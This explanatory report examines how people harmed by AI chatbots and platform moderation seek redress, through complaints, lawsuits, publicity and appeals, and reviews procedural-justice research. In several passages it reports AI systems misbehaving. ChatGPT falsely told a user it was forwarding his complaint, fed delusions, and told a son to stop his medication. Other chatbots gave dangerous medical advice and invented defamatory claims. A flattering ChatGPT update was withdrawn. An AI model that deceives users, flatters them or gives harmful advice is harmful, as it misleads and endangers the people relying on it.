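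Some people do not complain because they do not know they have been harmed. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in New York State who believed that ChatGPT was conscious. He spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI and kept the plan secret from the company. He understood what had happened to him only when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. A private reply to Brooks could not have alerted him in this way. James then joined the Human Line, a support group that Brooks helped to found and that now has about 200 members.

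Another founder of the group, Etienne Brisson, wrote to about 25 people who had described similar experiences on Reddit. Ten replied, and six of their accounts involved a death or a hospital stay. People with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to reply, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common serious harm is, but they show that there were serious cases the news had not reported.

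In March 2025 a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that ChatGPT had told her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. The FTC received seven complaints that blamed chatbots for causing or worsening delusions and paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. The magazine WIRED, which obtained complaint files through a public records request, reported that about 200 complaints mentioned ChatGPT and that several people had turned to the FTC because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI. The agency uses complaints to look for patterns and decide whom to investigate, but does not resolve them individually.

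Seven is a tiny number beside OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 of 800 million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate measures something broader, since it covers the whole world and includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT had harmed even one in a thousand of those 560,000 people, 560 would have had reason to complain.

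Successful private complaints are harder to find, and OpenAI's published figures on correction requests do not count them separately. Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is the best-documented case that comes close.

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Moffatt complained with a screenshot, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt refused it and applied to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims where people usually represent themselves. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The case became famous because of the ruling, so publicity did not cause the outcome.

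Moffatt had three advantages that Brooks lacked: a screenshot of a single false sentence, a loss he could calculate to the cent, and access to a low-cost tribunal.

### What courts have decided

Lawsuits leave better records than support emails, but a court complaint contains one side's allegations. The table separates those allegations from what courts have decided.

| Case | Allegation | Decision | What the claimant got |
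|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Nothing |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Meta's AI falsely linked him to the Capitol riot | None; settled August 2025 | Undisclosed terms and a role advising Meta |
| Starbuck v. Google | Google's AI made false claims about him | Suit may proceed, July 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | AI Overview said a state was suing the company | No trial by late 2025 | Nothing by then |
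| Garcia and four other suits v. Character.AI and Google | Chatbots harmed children | None on liability; settlement agreed January 2026 | Undisclosed terms |
| Brooks v. OpenAI | ChatGPT caused a delusional episode | None by March 2026 | Nothing by then |

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, lost his defamation suit against OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly described Walters as a defendant accused of stealing from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon realised this was false and did not publish it. The court held that a reasonable reader, given OpenAI's warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI was negligent, and no loss to Walters. He could not recover punitive damages because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia law requires in defamation cases.

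Complaining first can matter in court even if the company does nothing, because it puts the company on notice. Robby Starbuck's suits rely on this. He alleges that he told both companies about the false statements, that their systems kept repeating them, and that Meta responded by blocking his name. Meta settled before any court ruled on the claim. Starbuck also has a large online following, so his settlement is weak evidence of what an unknown person could expect.

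Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading that the state's attorney general was suing it. This would be the kind of financial loss that Walters could not show. Outside the United States, some claimants have already won. In addition to the Munich injunction, a Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation its autocomplete suggestions had damaged, according to Xiao and colleagues.

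The injury suits are more serious and further from a ruling. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, seeking damages, warning labels, a redesign that discourages dependency and an independent monitor to audit the company. His lawyers took the case without charging him upfront, which allows people to sue who couldn't otherwise afford to. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking, and by March 2026 it had not filed a defence.

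Others have sued over harm from advice, for which none of the main EU and American rules sets a complaint deadline. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In October 2026 the non-profit Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

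In another case, a woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is harder to make when someone has already reported the danger to the company.

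The risk of being sued may also discourage honest replies. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, but they do let them use a company's written admissions. The support worker who told Brooks that OpenAI's safeguards had failed gave him a more useful answer than any template, and perhaps evidence he could use in court. A company that worries about creating such evidence has a reason to keep its replies vague, unless the law protects apologies and explanations made during a complaint.

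### The Character.AI settlements and bankruptcy

Garcia's case against Character.AI went furthest. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed, and on 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. The agreement covered Google and Character.AI's two founders, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The families' lawyers and the company later promised in a joint statement to work together on young people's safety.

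The defendants did not admit liability, and the terms are confidential. According to Levine's *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026), no defendant had been found liable in the remaining cases by June 2026, and there was no public claim form for other families. Another family seeking a settlement has to sue without knowing what the earlier families received. The settlements also left the main legal questions open (Calvert, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, 2026).

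On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August and had spent $56.1 million on computing since January.

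A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, though not those against other defendants such as Google. People with unpaid claims generally have to wait alongside other creditors. Character.AI owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs has bid $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration, for the chatbot platform, and Disney has bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Together, the bids offer less cash than the company owes.

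The court is due to consider the sale of Character.AI on 7 and 8 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Bankruptcy courts often let buyers take a company's assets free of earlier claims. Dozens of state attorneys general have asked for any sale to include conditions on child safety, age checks and privacy.

The sale would also transfer 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The conversations in those accounts may be the only evidence for families who have not yet sued. Character.AI has reminded users that they can download their data, but this does not help a parent who cannot open a dead child's account, or someone like Crecente, who never had an account.

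## Whether public complaints get better treatment

Complaints on Twitter, now X, are better evidence of whether going public helps than news stories or court files. Researchers can collect the ignored complaints as well as the answered ones, and can see how large an audience each complainant had. News stories and court files leave out most people who complained and got nowhere, so they cannot show whether going public helped the people in them. Most research on Twitter complaints concerns airlines, which had teams answering complaints on the site by the mid-2010s.

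### Followers and replies

Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann (2018), in *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service*, collected more than three million tweets that mentioned seven large US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. A program flagged tweets as complaints by their wording, and a hand check of 8,700 found that 84.5% were complaints. The researchers kept only the tweet that opened each exchange, which left 173,662.

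The airlines answered 46% of the public complaints, ranging from 36% at Southwest to 57% at American Airlines. Companies expect their call centres to deal with every caller, so complaining publicly was not an especially reliable way to get an answer.

Customers with more followers did better. Gunarathne and colleagues report that the odds of a reply rose by 5.5% for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of followers, which means each time the number of followers multiplied by about 2.7. That figure is too low. It comes from a probit model, whose coefficients do not convert directly into odds. They also ran a logistic model, whose coefficients do convert, and it gives about 9%:

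ln(odds of a reply) = 0.0878 × ln(followers) + other factors

Going from 100 followers to 10,000 adds 4.6 to ln(followers), which multiplies the odds of a reply by about 1.5. If an airline answered 45% of complaints from customers with 100 followers, it would answer about 55% of similar complaints from customers with 10,000. This advantage is much smaller than stories about celebrities suggest.

The effect was steepest among people with fewer than 52 followers. Fear of bad publicity can hardly explain why an airline would prefer someone with 50 followers to someone with five, but staff may have mistaken nearly empty accounts for fake ones. Only customers with more than about 600 followers got faster replies, and this may not hold for every airline. In Simon Business School's *Do Brands Care About You or Your Social Media Popularity?* (2015), Seidmann suggested that American Airlines might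 take longer to answer influential customers, to avoid setting off a crisis with a hasty reply.

The researchers controlled for the airline, the day of the week, the number of complaints in the previous hour, retweets, and the subject and style of the complaint, which they sorted into 40 groups. They could not see how much each customer spent, which could have affected the results if frequent flyers have more followers and airlines favour them for their money. A survey of some of the complainers found no sign that the influential ones spent more.

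Other features of a complaint mattered as much as the audience. The table converts the coefficients of the logistic model into odds.

| Feature of the complaint | Change in the odds of a reply |
|---|---|
| 100 times as many followers | 50% higher |
| Also mentions a partner company, such as a wi-fi provider | 16% lower |
| Also mentions a rival airline | 19% lower |
| Contains offensive words | 35% lower |
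| Contains a web link | 46% lower |
| Also mentions friends or other individuals, but no company | 57% lower |

Complaints that tagged other people, and so were more public, tended to get fewer replies. Angry complainants also did worse, which is a poor way to handle complaints for any company whose worst failures are likely to produce the angriest messages.

Rui and Seidmann argue on LSE's business blog that giving influential customers priority is unfair by every common standard, because it doesn't treat customers equally, reward their contributions, or follow need. A company could have reason to respond faster when many people have seen a harmful answer, since that is part of the harm, but a follower count describes only the person complaining.

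### What a reply was worth

For a separate study, *Whose and What Social Media Complaints Have Happier Resolutions?*, Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann (2017) messaged 1,500 customers of one airline soon after it had replied to them at least twice. Of the 503 who answered, 53.2% felt worse after the exchange, 19.8% felt better, and 10.6% thought the airline had solved their problem. The 2018 study repeated the survey across all seven airlines, with almost the same results.

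Influential customers were happier in this study too. Each extra point on the Klout score, a 100-point measure of online influence, raised the odds of feeling better by 3.2%. A customer one standard deviation (about 14 points) above the average had roughly 1.6 times the odds of an average customer. Influential customers may have received better service, or cheerful people may be both more popular and easier to please. The researchers could not rule out the second explanation, although they controlled for each customer's personality, which they estimated from past tweets.

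Airline customers who complained about staff or customer service felt worse more often than those who complained about delays or lost bags. Customers whom the airline passed to another department also felt worse more often. Both findings fit Allan Brooks's exchange with OpenAI, in which each new reply gave him another reason to complain.

The researchers also contacted 222 customers whom the airline had ignored. Only 38 answered, too few for firm conclusions, but 31 of them said they would probably complain on Twitter again.

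### Race, in public and in private

The same research group later used facial recognition on profile photos to estimate the race of customers behind more than 57,000 complaints to US airlines. *Racial bias in customer service* (Rui, 2024) reports that the airlines answered 49.5% of complaints from white customers, 50.07% from Asian customers and 44.78% from Black customers. After allowing for other differences, Black customers were 12% less likely than white customers to get a reply, according to Pitt Business. The gap disappeared when staff had no photo to see, the group reported in *Racial Bias in Customer Service* (2022). This is good evidence that the photos caused the gap, and it suggests that hiding them from the staff who reply would be an easy remedy.

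Making complaints private would not be enough to prevent racial discrimination. Behavioral Scientist's *Racism in Customer Service* describes an experiment in which researchers emailed thousands of American hotels from invented accounts to ask for restaurant recommendations. They found widespread discrimination, often too subtle for a single customer to notice. An email address or a complaint form can reveal a name, which can suggest race much as a photo does.

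### Who complains at all

Differences in how companies treat complaints affect only people who complain, and many harmed people never do. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2016) matched several million tweets about seven US airlines with records of flight delays. Worse delays brought more tweets, and the same delay brought at least twice as many when the airline dominated the local airport, presumably because travellers there could not easily switch airlines.

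Their explanation is a bargain between customer and company. Complaining takes effort, so it is worthwhile for the customer only if the company is likely to offer something worth more than that effort. The company has reason to offer it only if it costs less than losing the customer's future business. The airlines' behaviour was consistent with this, as they were most likely to answer people from cities they dominated and people who mentioned their frequent-flyer schemes.

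Someone who is harmed by an AI product but doesn't use it has no future business to withhold. On this model, a developer has no commercial reason to give anything to a non-user its chatbot has defamed, unless a law, a court or bad publicity creates one. This may be the best argument for publicity, because it applies to the people who have the least leverage when they complain privately.

The airline research does not show which communities stay silent. This matters for AI because a developer that fixes the most common complaints first will help the groups that complain most readily before others, even if its staff treat every complaint the same way.

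Helping someone who complains publicly can improve their opinion of a company but also make them more likely to complain again. Ma, Sun and Kekre (2015) found this in *The Squeaky Wheel Gets the Grease*, which followed 714 Twitter users who commented on a large American telecommunications company between February and December 2010. Ma explained in *Tweeting responses to complaints on social media triggers new complaints* (2015) that people complain partly to get a company's attention, and do so more readily once they know it is listening.

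*Beware of Twitter's Squeaky Wheel Trap*, from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports that the replies still reduced complaints on balance. The sample favoured active users, so the result may not hold for people who rarely post, and it depends on a statistical model of users' changing moods. Even so, the study gives reason not to judge a complaint system by how few complaints arrive, because a rise may mean that people have started to trust it.

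Companies may conclude that they should move complaints out of public view. *Why You Shouldn't Hug Your Haters on Social Media* (American Marketing Association, 2021) describes a *Journal of Marketing* study in which companies that answered recall complaints at length in public had lower share returns and more complaints afterwards than companies that moved the conversation elsewhere. One of the researchers advised managers to avoid long public exchanges. A private reply can be kinder to the complainant, but the advice is meant to protect the company, which benefits from the quiet whether or not it solves the problem.

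### An experiment with publicity itself

All the airline customers complained in public, so comparing them cannot show what publicity adds. Testing that requires making the same complaint publicly about some organisations and privately about others, chosen at random. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) did this in China in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, dividing firms at random into groups. When a firm in one group broke pollution limits, the regulator received a private appeal about it. For firms in another group, the appeal appeared publicly on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter. A control group drew no appeals.

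Public appeals about polluting firms in China cut violations by more than 60%. Private appeals brought smaller improvements, according to the published version of the study. *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that when the researchers increased the likes and shares on some of the public appeals, regulators became 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to inspect the site. Pollution did not rise at the firms that nobody had complained about, so regulators do not seem to have neglected them to deal with the others.

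This experiment is the best evidence that publicity causes better treatment. But the appeals went to a regulator with power over the polluter, and they relied on official emissions readings that nobody had to take on trust. Someone who posts about a chatbot's answer usually addresses the company at fault and offers a screenshot as proof. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for complaining publicly to an authority than for complaining publicly to a developer.

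### Meta's press office and its list of prominent users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is more comparable to AI companies because it relies on automated systems to find and ban accounts that break its rules. In 2025 more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, often for alleged child sexual exploitation.

"Lucia", a 21-year-old in Texas, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks on that charge. She appealed, and Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with its press office (BBC, *Angry, confused and worried about police*, 2025). Michelle DeMelo, a Canadian with several online businesses, got her accounts back a day after the BBC asked about them (BBC, *'There is a problem'*, 2025). By contrast, when Sam Tall, a 21-year-old from Bournemouth, appealed through the ordinary channel, Meta rejected the appeal two minutes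 later.

"Ryan", a former teacher in London, had the opposite experience. Meta banned him in May over the same rule, and the BBC understood that a human moderator upheld the ban in June. At the end of July the company restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked about his case, Meta banned him from Instagram again and, for the first time, from Facebook. He got Facebook back two days later, but not Instagram.

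Meta did not comment on these cases, so nobody outside the company knows why Ryan lost his account twice. The BBC reported that Meta frequently overturned bans after its questions but did not say how often. Journalists also tend to pick people with convincing stories, who would probably win any careful review, so the press office may have helped just by getting a person to review their cases. Accounts could also be recovered without publicity. Brittany Watson, who started a petition about the bans, had regained hers after nine days.

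Her petition passed 36,000 signatures without getting Meta to admit a general problem with accounts. A journalist's email about one person helped that person more than the petition helped users in general.

The pattern continued in 2026. Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on the day of the movement's October rallies and restored it within hours, according to InternetUA's *Meta відновила акаунт No Kings після блокування під час протестів у США* (2026). Meta apologised and blamed an automated system, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). In November, after activists from India's Congress party entered Meta's offices in Delhi, two of the party's accounts were restored, but thousands of other accounts that had criticised the government remained restricted, according to InternetUA's *Активісти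 в Делі вимагають від Meta відновити акаунти лідерів партії в Instagram* (2026).

A large following did not guarantee a successful appeal. Meta banned an English-teaching page with almost a million followers and refused its appeal without identifying the offending post, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times.

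Meta has also given some people better treatment before they complain. Under a programme called cross-check, posts by listed politicians, celebrities and business partners got extra review before Meta removed them. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that the list had grown to millions of accounts. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, concluded in 2022 that cross-check mainly served Meta's business interests. It also found that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, during which the posts could stay up (*Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*).

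Meta defended cross-check, which gives posts by listed users extra review before removal, on the grounds that wrongly removing a prominent post does more damage. That is sometimes true, for example of a news report. But the delay can hurt people who are not on the list. In 2019 a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. Cross-check kept moderators from removing the images for more than a day, and 56 million people saw them, according to the Wall Street Journal.

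### The case for publicity

People who advise going public can reasonably argue that a post is free, warns others, and puts pressure on a company that has ignored private messages, though each claim is only partly true.

Posting a complaint publicly costs nothing, while a lawyer may cost thousands. But a post is useful only if someone notices it, and few complainants have the audience that Drew Crecente's brother had. Among the airlines, a large following brought an advantage of perhaps ten percentage points. Press attention is probably far more unequal. Over 500 people contacted the BBC about their bans, and its two articles tell the stories of eight.

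Publicity can have other drawbacks for the person complaining. Lucia and Ryan used false names, since few people want their real names linked to an accusation of child abuse, even a false one. Brooks had to let strangers read about his delusion to tell his story. When victims of fake nude images speak out, more people may look for the images.

The strongest of the three claims is that a public complaint warns others. James, who had believed that ChatGPT was conscious, recognised his own delusion only by reading about Brooks. But reporters choose vivid stories, so the public hears more about chatbots that claim to be conscious than about chatbots that give wrong advice on benefits, even though the wrong advice may cost more people money. The company could warn affected users directly, and a regulator could publish complaints without names, so warnings need not depend on a victim's willingness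 to appear in the news.

A public complaint about defamation repeats the false claim. Mark Walters's lawsuit exposed far more readers to an accusation that ChatGPT had made to one journalist, though with a correction attached. Publicity suits someone when the false accusation has already spread widely. If only a few people have seen it, privately sending them a correction does less damage. AI summaries can also draw on an article that links the person's name to a crime, and may repeat the accusation without the denial.

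The Chinese experiment shows that public pressure can force change, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025 after public mockery. But companies under pressure often do only enough to end the public attention. Meta restored individual accounts but denied a wider problem, and Character.AI deleted one persona without answering Crecente's question about copies. Pressure works better when critics know what to ask for and keep checking whether they got it, which most harmed people can't do alone.

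### From airlines to AI companies

The airline studies measure whether a company replied, which is a poor guide to how an AI company handles complaints. Brooks, for example, got several replies. Airlines ignored complaints partly because people had to write the replies. A developer can now have a chatbot answer every message within seconds, so its reply rate could approach 100% without anyone reading a complaint.

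Complaints about AI outputs also differ from complaints to airlines. An airline can look up a cancelled flight and rebook the passenger, but an AI developer may need the whole conversation to judge what happened, and a tweet seldom includes it. The airline customers had also bought tickets, while many people harmed by AI outputs have bought nothing. Gunarathne and colleagues warn against extending their results to other industries, and their data come from Twitter a decade ago.

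The evidence about staff is more likely to apply to complaints about AI. Nobody has shown that the airlines told employees to favour popular or white customers, and the photo result suggests that employees reacted to what they saw on screen. A developer can prevent some of this favouritism by hiding names, photos and follower counts from whoever decides a complaint, unless the complaint is about that name or face.

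Outsiders cannot repeat the airline research using private complaints to OpenAI or Character.AI, because they cannot see the ones that went unanswered. The companies could use their own records to check whether a complaint that arrived through the press office got a faster or fuller remedy than a similar one sent through the form.

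## What experiments show about fair procedures

A company can handle complaints unfairly by favouring people with large followings, ignoring the complainant's evidence, giving no reasons or refusing to revisit a mistake. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how such features of a procedure affect people, whether or not they win. Most of the older research concerns courts, workplaces and the police, but researchers now run similar experiments on decisions made by software.

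### Control over the evidence and over the decision

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, set out the first theory of fair procedures in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one of their laboratory experiments, students ran rival companies in a business game and then faced a hearing on whether a teammate had spied on the other side. In some hearings, each side had its own advocate, who chose and presented its evidence. In others, one investigator presented the evidence for both sides. Students rated the hearings with their own advocates as fairer, whether they won or lost.

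Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing process control, which is influence over what evidence the judge hears and how, from decision control, which is the power to settle the matter. They argued that people in a serious dispute will leave the decision to a neutral judge if they can control their own evidence, because they expect good evidence to bring a fair result. On this theory, people value a fair procedure as a means to a fair result.

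Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) applied the distinction to software in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*. Process control might mean choosing what data an algorithm uses, and they use "outcome control" for the ability to appeal against its result or change it.

People who complain about AI outputs often have neither kind of control. Allan Brooks offered OpenAI his full transcripts, and the support team replied with advice about settings. People harmed by an AI they didn't use have even less control over the evidence, because they seldom have a record of the conversation.

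### Leventhal's six rules

In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), the psychologist Gerald Leventhal criticised theories of fairness based only on who got what, and proposed six rules that people use to judge a procedure. He arrived at the rules by argument rather than experiment, but later researchers based many of their questionnaires on them. Each rule also corresponds to a fault in how companies have handled complaints.

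| Rule | What it requires | Where a company fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for different people and at different times | Meta restored some accounts within hours of a question from the BBC |
| Lack of bias | A decider with no stake in the result and no fixed opinion | AI developers judge complaints about their own models |
| Accuracy | Good information | OpenAI relies on the complainant's proof when facts are in dispute |
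| Correctability | A way to reverse a wrong decision | OpenAI offers an appeal to a user it bans for harassment, but not to the person harassed |
| Representation | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | Xiao and colleagues found no incident in which harmed people helped to change a product or policy |
| Ethics | Methods that are morally acceptable, which excludes deception | ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it was passing on his complaint |

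Leventhal defended correctability because "even the most well-intentioned and competent decision-makers commit errors or oversights" (quoted by Lee and colleagues). He expected people to weigh the rules differently depending on the situation, and the rules can conflict. For example, the 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images in the United States is consistent, but it leaves platforms little time to check whether a request is genuine. Speed is not one of the six rules, although a victim of a fake nude image may need it more than any of them.

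### Being heard when nothing will change

In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that Thibaut and Walker had found only part of the explanation. They thought people also care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and judge it by how authorities treat them. A judge who listens and answers respectfully shows a losing party that the community still values them. If this is right, people should value a chance to state their case even when it can't affect the result.

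Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 students a task and set a target for how much work to do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target. Others could speak only afterwards, when nothing they said would change it, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say.

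The comparison separates two benefits of voice:

(before − no voice) = (after − no voice) + (before − after)

The first term on the right is the value of being heard without any influence, and the second is the value of possible influence. Both were positive, so Thibaut and Walker's explanation and Lind and Tyler's each account for part of the effect. But the students had suffered no harm, only the minor disappointment of an unwelcome target in a laboratory task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that being heard would matter as much to someone whom a chatbot had called a criminal.

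People complain about an AI output after it appears but before the company decides what to do. The company can therefore offer the better kind of voice by asking for the complainant's account before it rules. Even a small change to a form can help. In an experiment reported in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), Americans reported offensive posts through different versions of a form. They felt they had more voice when the form included a box for their own words. However, the researchers had chosen the posts, and participants rated the form without seeing how a platform would respond.

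People judge a procedure as fairer when the decision-maker justifies the decision, whether or not they had a chance to speak, according to evidence Bies reviews in *Beyond 'Voice'*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) found something similar in groups that used AI to help them decide on proposals. Participants' willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Those on the losing side wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and one suggested that a sentence or two of explanation would be enough.

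Giving people a say can also backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues found in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979) that people who had a say and then learned that someone else thought the result unfair could be more dissatisfied than people who had no say. People who complain to AI companies are likely to find others who agree with them, as Brooks did when he helped found a support group. A company that asks for their story and then ignores it may therefore leave them angrier than if it had never asked.

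### What an appeal adds

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which participants faced an unfavourable social media moderation decision, with either no appeal or one of several kinds. None of the appeals improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy participants found the decision, or how much control they felt they had. If being heard is valuable in itself, an appeal should have made the decision feel fairer even to people who lost.

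The experiment is weaker evidence against appeals than it may seem. As Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod*, the scenarios were hypothetical and the appeals could not change the outcome, so the result concerns only appeals that always fail. By contrast, the students studied by Lind, Kanfer and Earley valued speaking after the decision. They spoke to the experimenter in charge of the session, whereas people who write to a platform may doubt that anyone reads their message. Atreja and colleagues report that some social media users have described appealing as "speaking into a void".

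In their written responses, Vaccaro and colleagues' participants disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to automation and the system's inconsistency, and questioned the purpose of moderating content at all. An appeal limited to whether one decision followed the rules cannot address those objections. Facebook's former "real name" policy had the same problem. Its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Brown Eyes, and many of them appealed. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but asked in The Washington Post what would happen to everyone else.

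Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues then held nine design workshops with artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, three groups that content moderation has often harmed. Participants mainly suggested that platforms include people like them in decisions, communicate better and treat users with compassion. The workshops averaged fewer than four people and did not test whether the ideas worked.

Atreja and colleagues ran a field experiment on appeals with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million users. For four months, they randomly split banned users who appealed into two groups. One group used Reddit's ordinary process, which takes little effort. The other had to answer questions about their past behaviour and the community's rules before moderators could see their appeal.

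About 70% of the second group gave up, including the writers of 91.3% of the appeals that used toxic language. Yet moderators granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups. If each group had 100 people appealing and ten appeals granted, moderators would have read 100 appeals in the first group and only 30 in the second.

This suggests that a developer with thousands of complaints could ask for more information at the start without rejecting more good cases. But equal totals don't prove that the same kinds of people won. Some people with good cases may have given up, while others won because the questions helped them explain themselves. The users were also appealing a penalty for breaking rules, so it made sense to ask them to reflect on their behaviour. A grieving parent may abandon a long form even if their complaint is sincere. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge this danger and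 cite research in which people who had reported online harassment found the process burdensome and ineffective.

Some procedures let people change a result themselves rather than appeal for a different one. Lee and colleagues studied one such procedure with 71 people in 23 groups, who used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Participants rated the fairness of the result three times: after seeing it, after an explanation of the algorithm and everyone's preferences, and after a chance to discuss and change the division.

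Some people accepted the result once the explanation showed them that others had wanted different things, but it made other people notice for the first time that someone had done badly. It also led 12 people to blame disappointing results on the participants' own ratings instead of the algorithm. One of them said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". An AI developer's explanation could shift blame in the same way. If a company tells a complainant how a user's wording led to a harmful answer, the explanation may be accurate, but the user did not design the system that gave it.

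Ratings of fairness improved after people gained control over the division, even though only five groups (about 22%) changed anything. Every group went through the stages in the same order, so the discussion, extra time or familiarity with the algorithm may have caused part of the improvement. The participants were also dividing snacks among equals. A person harmed by an AI system's answers cannot adjust them, and a company that let complainants do so would soon receive requests to delete true statements.

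### Human and automated reviewers

People who complain about AI often ask for a human to review their complaint. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision that differed in who conducted the review, whether the person affected could take part, and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), participation and speed mattered more than who conducted the review.

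Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people may want human review partly because they see human reviewers as easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger general desire for control also preferred human review more strongly. But a complainant's photo or popularity can also influence a human reviewer, as the airline studies found.

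Wang and colleagues tested whether people want safeguards only because safeguards catch mistakes. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of AI hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the outset or an independent check for bias. This randomization let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the chance that someone would choose a system.

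| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the outset | 12.9 |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent check for bias | 6.8 |

If people valued an appeal only because it could reverse wrongful rejections, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The researchers measured the change:

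Δ = (effect of an appeal at 30% errors) − (effect of an appeal at 10% errors)

Job seekers valued the appeal about equally whether the system erred often or seldom. An appeal that works equally well in every case would help three times as many people at the higher error rate. If its value rose in proportion, from about 8 points to 23, the increase (Δ) would be about 16 points. The 90% confidence interval for Δ lay within 3 points of zero, inside the 5-point range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

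This fits Lind and Tyler's theory, but Wang and colleagues do not treat it as proof. Applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes. They may also have assumed that a system with an appeal made fewer mistakes than the description said. The appeal was free and took no time, and the employers were imaginary. Someone who complains about an AI output already knows something has gone wrong, and is likely to care more about whether the appeal works.

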